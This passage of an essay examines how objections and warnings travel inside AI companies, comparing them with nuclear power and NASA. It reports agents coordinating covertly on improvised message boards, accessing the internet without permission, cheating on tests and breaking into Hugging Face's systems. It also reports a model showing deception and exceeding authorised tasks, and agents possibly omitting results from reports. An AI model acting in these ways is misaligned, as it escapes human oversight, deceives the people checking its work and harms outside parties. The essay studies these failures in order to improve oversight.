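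Secrecy is a weaker excuse, although AI companies do have reasons to hide some details of their models from competitors and thieves. America's nuclear weapons sites also have secrets to protect, yet the safety board that advises on them still gets written answers to its recommendations. An AI company could publish a list of rejected objections with the technical details removed, or show the full list to a few outsiders with clearance. It would be harder to let any employee read every objection, as the NRC could with its internal website, if some objections described how to steal a model or make it dangerous.

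### Competition and the missing regulator

Competition is a stronger objection. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. If every 100 units of useful work now take 120 units of computing, the company gets about 17% less work from the same machines than a competitor without such monitoring. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued in a proposal on 1 December that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It called for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits, but did not say exactly where the first limit should be.

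American nuclear operators found a partial solution after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of problems, because a disaster at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. AI companies have a similar interest in preventing a competitor's disaster. But AI companies have more to gain by getting ahead, since a power company does not usually win its neighbour's customers by starting a reactor early.

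But some procedures put a company at a much greater competitive disadvantage than others. A company that delays a model for six months may lose its lead, but it loses very little by having someone spend a week on a critique and a manager spend a day answering it. A company that cites competition as a reason not to record objections is probably worried about what the objections would be.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on regulation. A reactor operator needs a licence, which a regulator can take away, but no American agency licenses the training of AI models. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and supported two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The bills could make outside checks more consistent, but neither would create the equivalent of a reactor licence.

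NASA may be a better comparison than nuclear power, because no outside body licenses its own crewed flights. After the Columbia accident, it had to create independent oversight within the agency, as an AI company would have to do within the company. The results since then, from Discovery in 2006 to Starliner, have been mixed. An AI company that copied NASA's rules could expect similarly mixed results, but it would have no inspector general or Congress to investigate when the rules failed.

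### When AI agents do the research

Nuclear power and spaceflight offer the least guidance on AI agents, which now do a growing share of AI companies' research. At Thiokol, people inspected the used boosters and saw the blackened grease for themselves. At an AI company, an agent may run an experiment overnight, read the results and give an engineer a one-page summary in the morning. If the agent leaves out an odd result, the engineer won't know there is anything to question. An agent doesn't risk losing a promotion by reporting bad news, but its training may have rewarded reports that please their readers, which is the problem Prendergast described in employees.

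The tamper-proof records in OpenAI's guidelines are a sensible response because they let a person check what the agent did, but somebody still has to read them. Suppose agents write 1,000 reports in a month and 20 of them are seriously misleading. A person who checks 50 reports at random against the raw records has a 64% chance of picking at least one misleading report. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 140. Random checks like these follow the same idea as the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, and they work only if the checker can recognise a misleading report.

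Using a second AI model as the checker would be much cheaper than using a human, but if both models learned from similar data, they may overlook the same things. A company could plant errors and compare how well AI and human checkers catch them. It could also let agents file objections and have engineers grade a random sample. Agents might produce thousands of objections a week, so the company would have to filter them before anyone answered, and the engineers would need to check some of those filtered out.

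## What happened when staff at AI companies objected

Most of what outsiders know about dissent at AI companies concerns OpenAI. Its staff may have had more to object to than staff elsewhere, or may have felt freer to object. At an AI company, as at Thiokol and NASA, a concern can be lost at any stage from noticing the fault to making the decision.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2025) recounts that he returned after a chaotic week and a mass revolt by employees, and that senior executives, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised questions about him. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of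 the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. If Hagey's account is right, the directors learned this only because she asked. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the company, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and Altman's signature.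 Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Jan Leike resigned that month. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling future, more capable systems. Leike wrote that he had disagreed for some time with the leadership about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's doubts had evidently reached the company's leaders, who, by his account, gave them too little weight.

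In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, but nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. By July, according to *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, OpenAI employees were still taking their worries to the press and podcasts.

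### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, which let agents that were meant to work separately exchange information. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

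On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), responders traced it to the message board, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a gap it knew about and later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Then the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

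These warnings failed at different points. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, so they had not heard what the team saw in May. The June alert did reach people who could consider stopping the evaluation, but they did not think it was serious enough. They might have decided differently if they had known that colleagues had seen the same thing a month earlier. In July the security team seems to have treated the outage as an ordinary security problem.

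It isn't clear that anyone objected. OpenAI's post records what the team observed in May, but not whether its members thought it dangerous, told a manager or asked for the training to stop. They may just have found it interesting. AI models have been finding unintended shortcuts in their tasks for at least a decade, so another one may have seemed normal, just as the damage to the O-rings came to seem normal at Marshall.

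OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. In the technical report, as quoted by Sabin, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the accompanying post it wrote that they "should have".

The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe automated alerts, responders are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the evaluation continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must justify continuing, much as Marshall normally required Thiokol to show that it was ready to fly.

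This will cause more interruptions. If one severe alert in 50 is real, and responders can clear half of the false ones in time, they will pause about 25 runs for each real problem. Tired responders may start to clear alerts too easily. The 30-minute limit applies to alerts from monitoring systems, but a researcher who merely finds an agent's behaviour odd, as someone may have done in May, still has to persuade a colleague that it matters.

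### What METR and Redwood investigated

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the break-in, a step that Platformer describes as voluntary. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the investigators found that around 1,200 agents had worked together on the message board to cheat on their test, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

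METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. All the warnings described above had come by 5 July. The outside investigators were studying what the agents did, so their report could not establish which employees had known about the danger or whom they had told. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for that information. Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

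METR has asked for deeper investigations in future. The Decoder's list of what investigators would need includes the ability to run the models involved, complete records of what those models did, searches of the training data, and interviews with staff. Interviews would be the most useful of these for finding out about dissent. The Rogers Commission learned of the Thiokol engineers' objections from their testimony, not from the company's fax.

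Governments may still get some of this information. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its internal documents. Messages from late May would help establish whether the team that saw the message board had tried to alert anyone.

Nightingale, the safety research group, found that AI agents had also been communicating through a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. Nightingale inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, the news reached somebody who acted on it, but OpenAI apparently chose not to tell the public. The evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show whether those employees warned the colleagues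 preparing the July tests.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Journal's sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Sinkewicz (2026) relays in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. But in later comments to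 Fortune, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face affair, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

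On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side in more detail:

- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI was still developing them at the time.
- Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
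- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had discussed this with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and taken sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.

All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared. They wrote that they had never had a chance to respond because nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

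OpenAI replied on X the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports this reply but none from the three bodies that received the letter.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear, as OpenAI maintains, or still being developed. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees, but it could publish the policies in force that summer, with any secrets removed. California's SB 53 might not help Korbak or Balesni much, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague with the power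 to investigate.

The researchers said their concern about monitoring had already reached directors and senior executives. The dismissals ended their contact with outsiders on OpenAI's behalf, and may also have discouraged other staff from raising concerns, even if OpenAI was right about the violations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post of 11 September in which Korbak said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleagues will remember that he had lost his job three weeks later, whatever the reason, and they can't check the company's explanation.

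The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not stop, and METR was one of the four organisations it named in November. Staff also got a clearer rule about talking to outsiders, though the researchers probably did not want the limits on Apollo's contact with unapproved employees.

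Lack of time can also keep people from objecting. David Robinson, whose resignation became public that same week, wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", according to Bot Mutiny.

### Pacing the Frontier

It is easier to object as part of a group. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI and that Wang coined the term "pacing".

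An employee who signs a letter with 393 colleagues is hard to single out. The letter also asked for something executives could support without admitting a mistake, because it dealt with the whole industry rather than a fault in one company's model. Companies soon adopted its language. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted in August that the leading developers had all settled on "pacing", which it called a "more anodyne term".

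In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents had alarmed executives as well as researchers, so Amodei might have written the essay without the staff's warning, though it appears to have reached him within weeks.

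The letter had less success with the government it was addressed to. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax". At the end of September he did get technology executives to sign a voluntary safety pledge, which he called "morally binding".

### Researchers who are hard to replace

Some AI researchers have enough bargaining power to argue with their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October, reported that a small group of them had gained great influence over company policy. Competition for talent had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

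Curi gives examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also said they had helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate, but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

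An economist would expect this, since staff who can easily find another job, or no longer need one, have less to lose by speaking up. But contractors and junior engineers lack this protection, and they may be the ones who notice the fault. The dismissals, which came to light the day before Curi's article appeared, show that specialised skills don't protect everyone. Researchers may also lose influence as AI agents take over more of their work.

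In a second report, on 24 November, Axios described a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary, Axios based the report on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the discussions. Some experts thought people could keep control of much more capable systems. Others wanted to pause training new models. They worried most about unreleased models.

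The executives had plainly heard these concerns, and answered that AI could bring medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress, and that China might overtake the United States if American companies held back. Amodei said that speed and safety did not necessarily conflict, and that Anthropic would not accelerate until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control. This disagreement is about how to weigh the risk, so a better channel for bad news would not resolve it.

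Twenty interviews also cannot show how many employees want a pause. People who agree to talk to a reporter about internal disputes are probably more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outsider and repeated every few months, would give a much better estimate.

### Holding back Astra

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI twice held back an Astra model over safety concerns. On 18 August it said it was pausing some of its work on models. It had also slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes worked against the goals OpenAI intended.

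Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after Altman's return, considered the pause a good sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

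OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI found the model unreliable and that it often ignored instructions. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

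In this case, the bad news reached the people making the decision and changed it. The testers had some advantages over the Thiokol engineers. They could compare their results with a standard, so they didn't have to persuade anyone with a hunch. OpenAI also had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ready to launch on 29 September at a fifth of Astra's price. And customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions, so safety and sales both favoured the same decision. A harder case would be a model that customers love but one engineer distrusts for reasons that no existing test can measure.

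Outsiders also don't know whether Jain's team reported the results and met no resistance, or whether the decision took a long argument. OpenAI could say which without revealing anything about the model.

### A false tip to the police

In one case at Anthropic, the main difficulty may have been noticing the problem at all. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on a number of real websites. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

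There is no sign that an employee raised the alarm and a manager ignored it. The remedy depends on how Anthropic spent the two months. If it took seven weeks to find the tip and one to report it, it needs to search its records sooner. If it found the tip in a week and then spent seven deciding what to say, the people who had the news caused the delay. Anthropic could clear this up by giving the date someone first saw the record.

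### Which cases become public

Reporters hear about resignations, dismissals and leaks, but rarely about an engineer whose doubt led a manager to fix a problem within days. Suppose staff at one company raise 400 serious doubts a year and managers settle 95% of them to everyone's satisfaction, while staff at another raise only 50 and managers settle 80%. The first company has 20 unhappy objectors and the second has 10. If half of them go to the press, the more open company will have twice as many public disputes, although it handles doubts better, and a company where everyone is too frightened to speak might have none.

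Some failures also stay hidden, so we can't assume that things are better than they look. People who dropped a concern, or left quietly under a legal agreement, don't appear in the news. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms gave former employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Some of the growth in public criticism since then may have come from people whom those terms no longer deterred, rather than from a change in how the company treats dissent.
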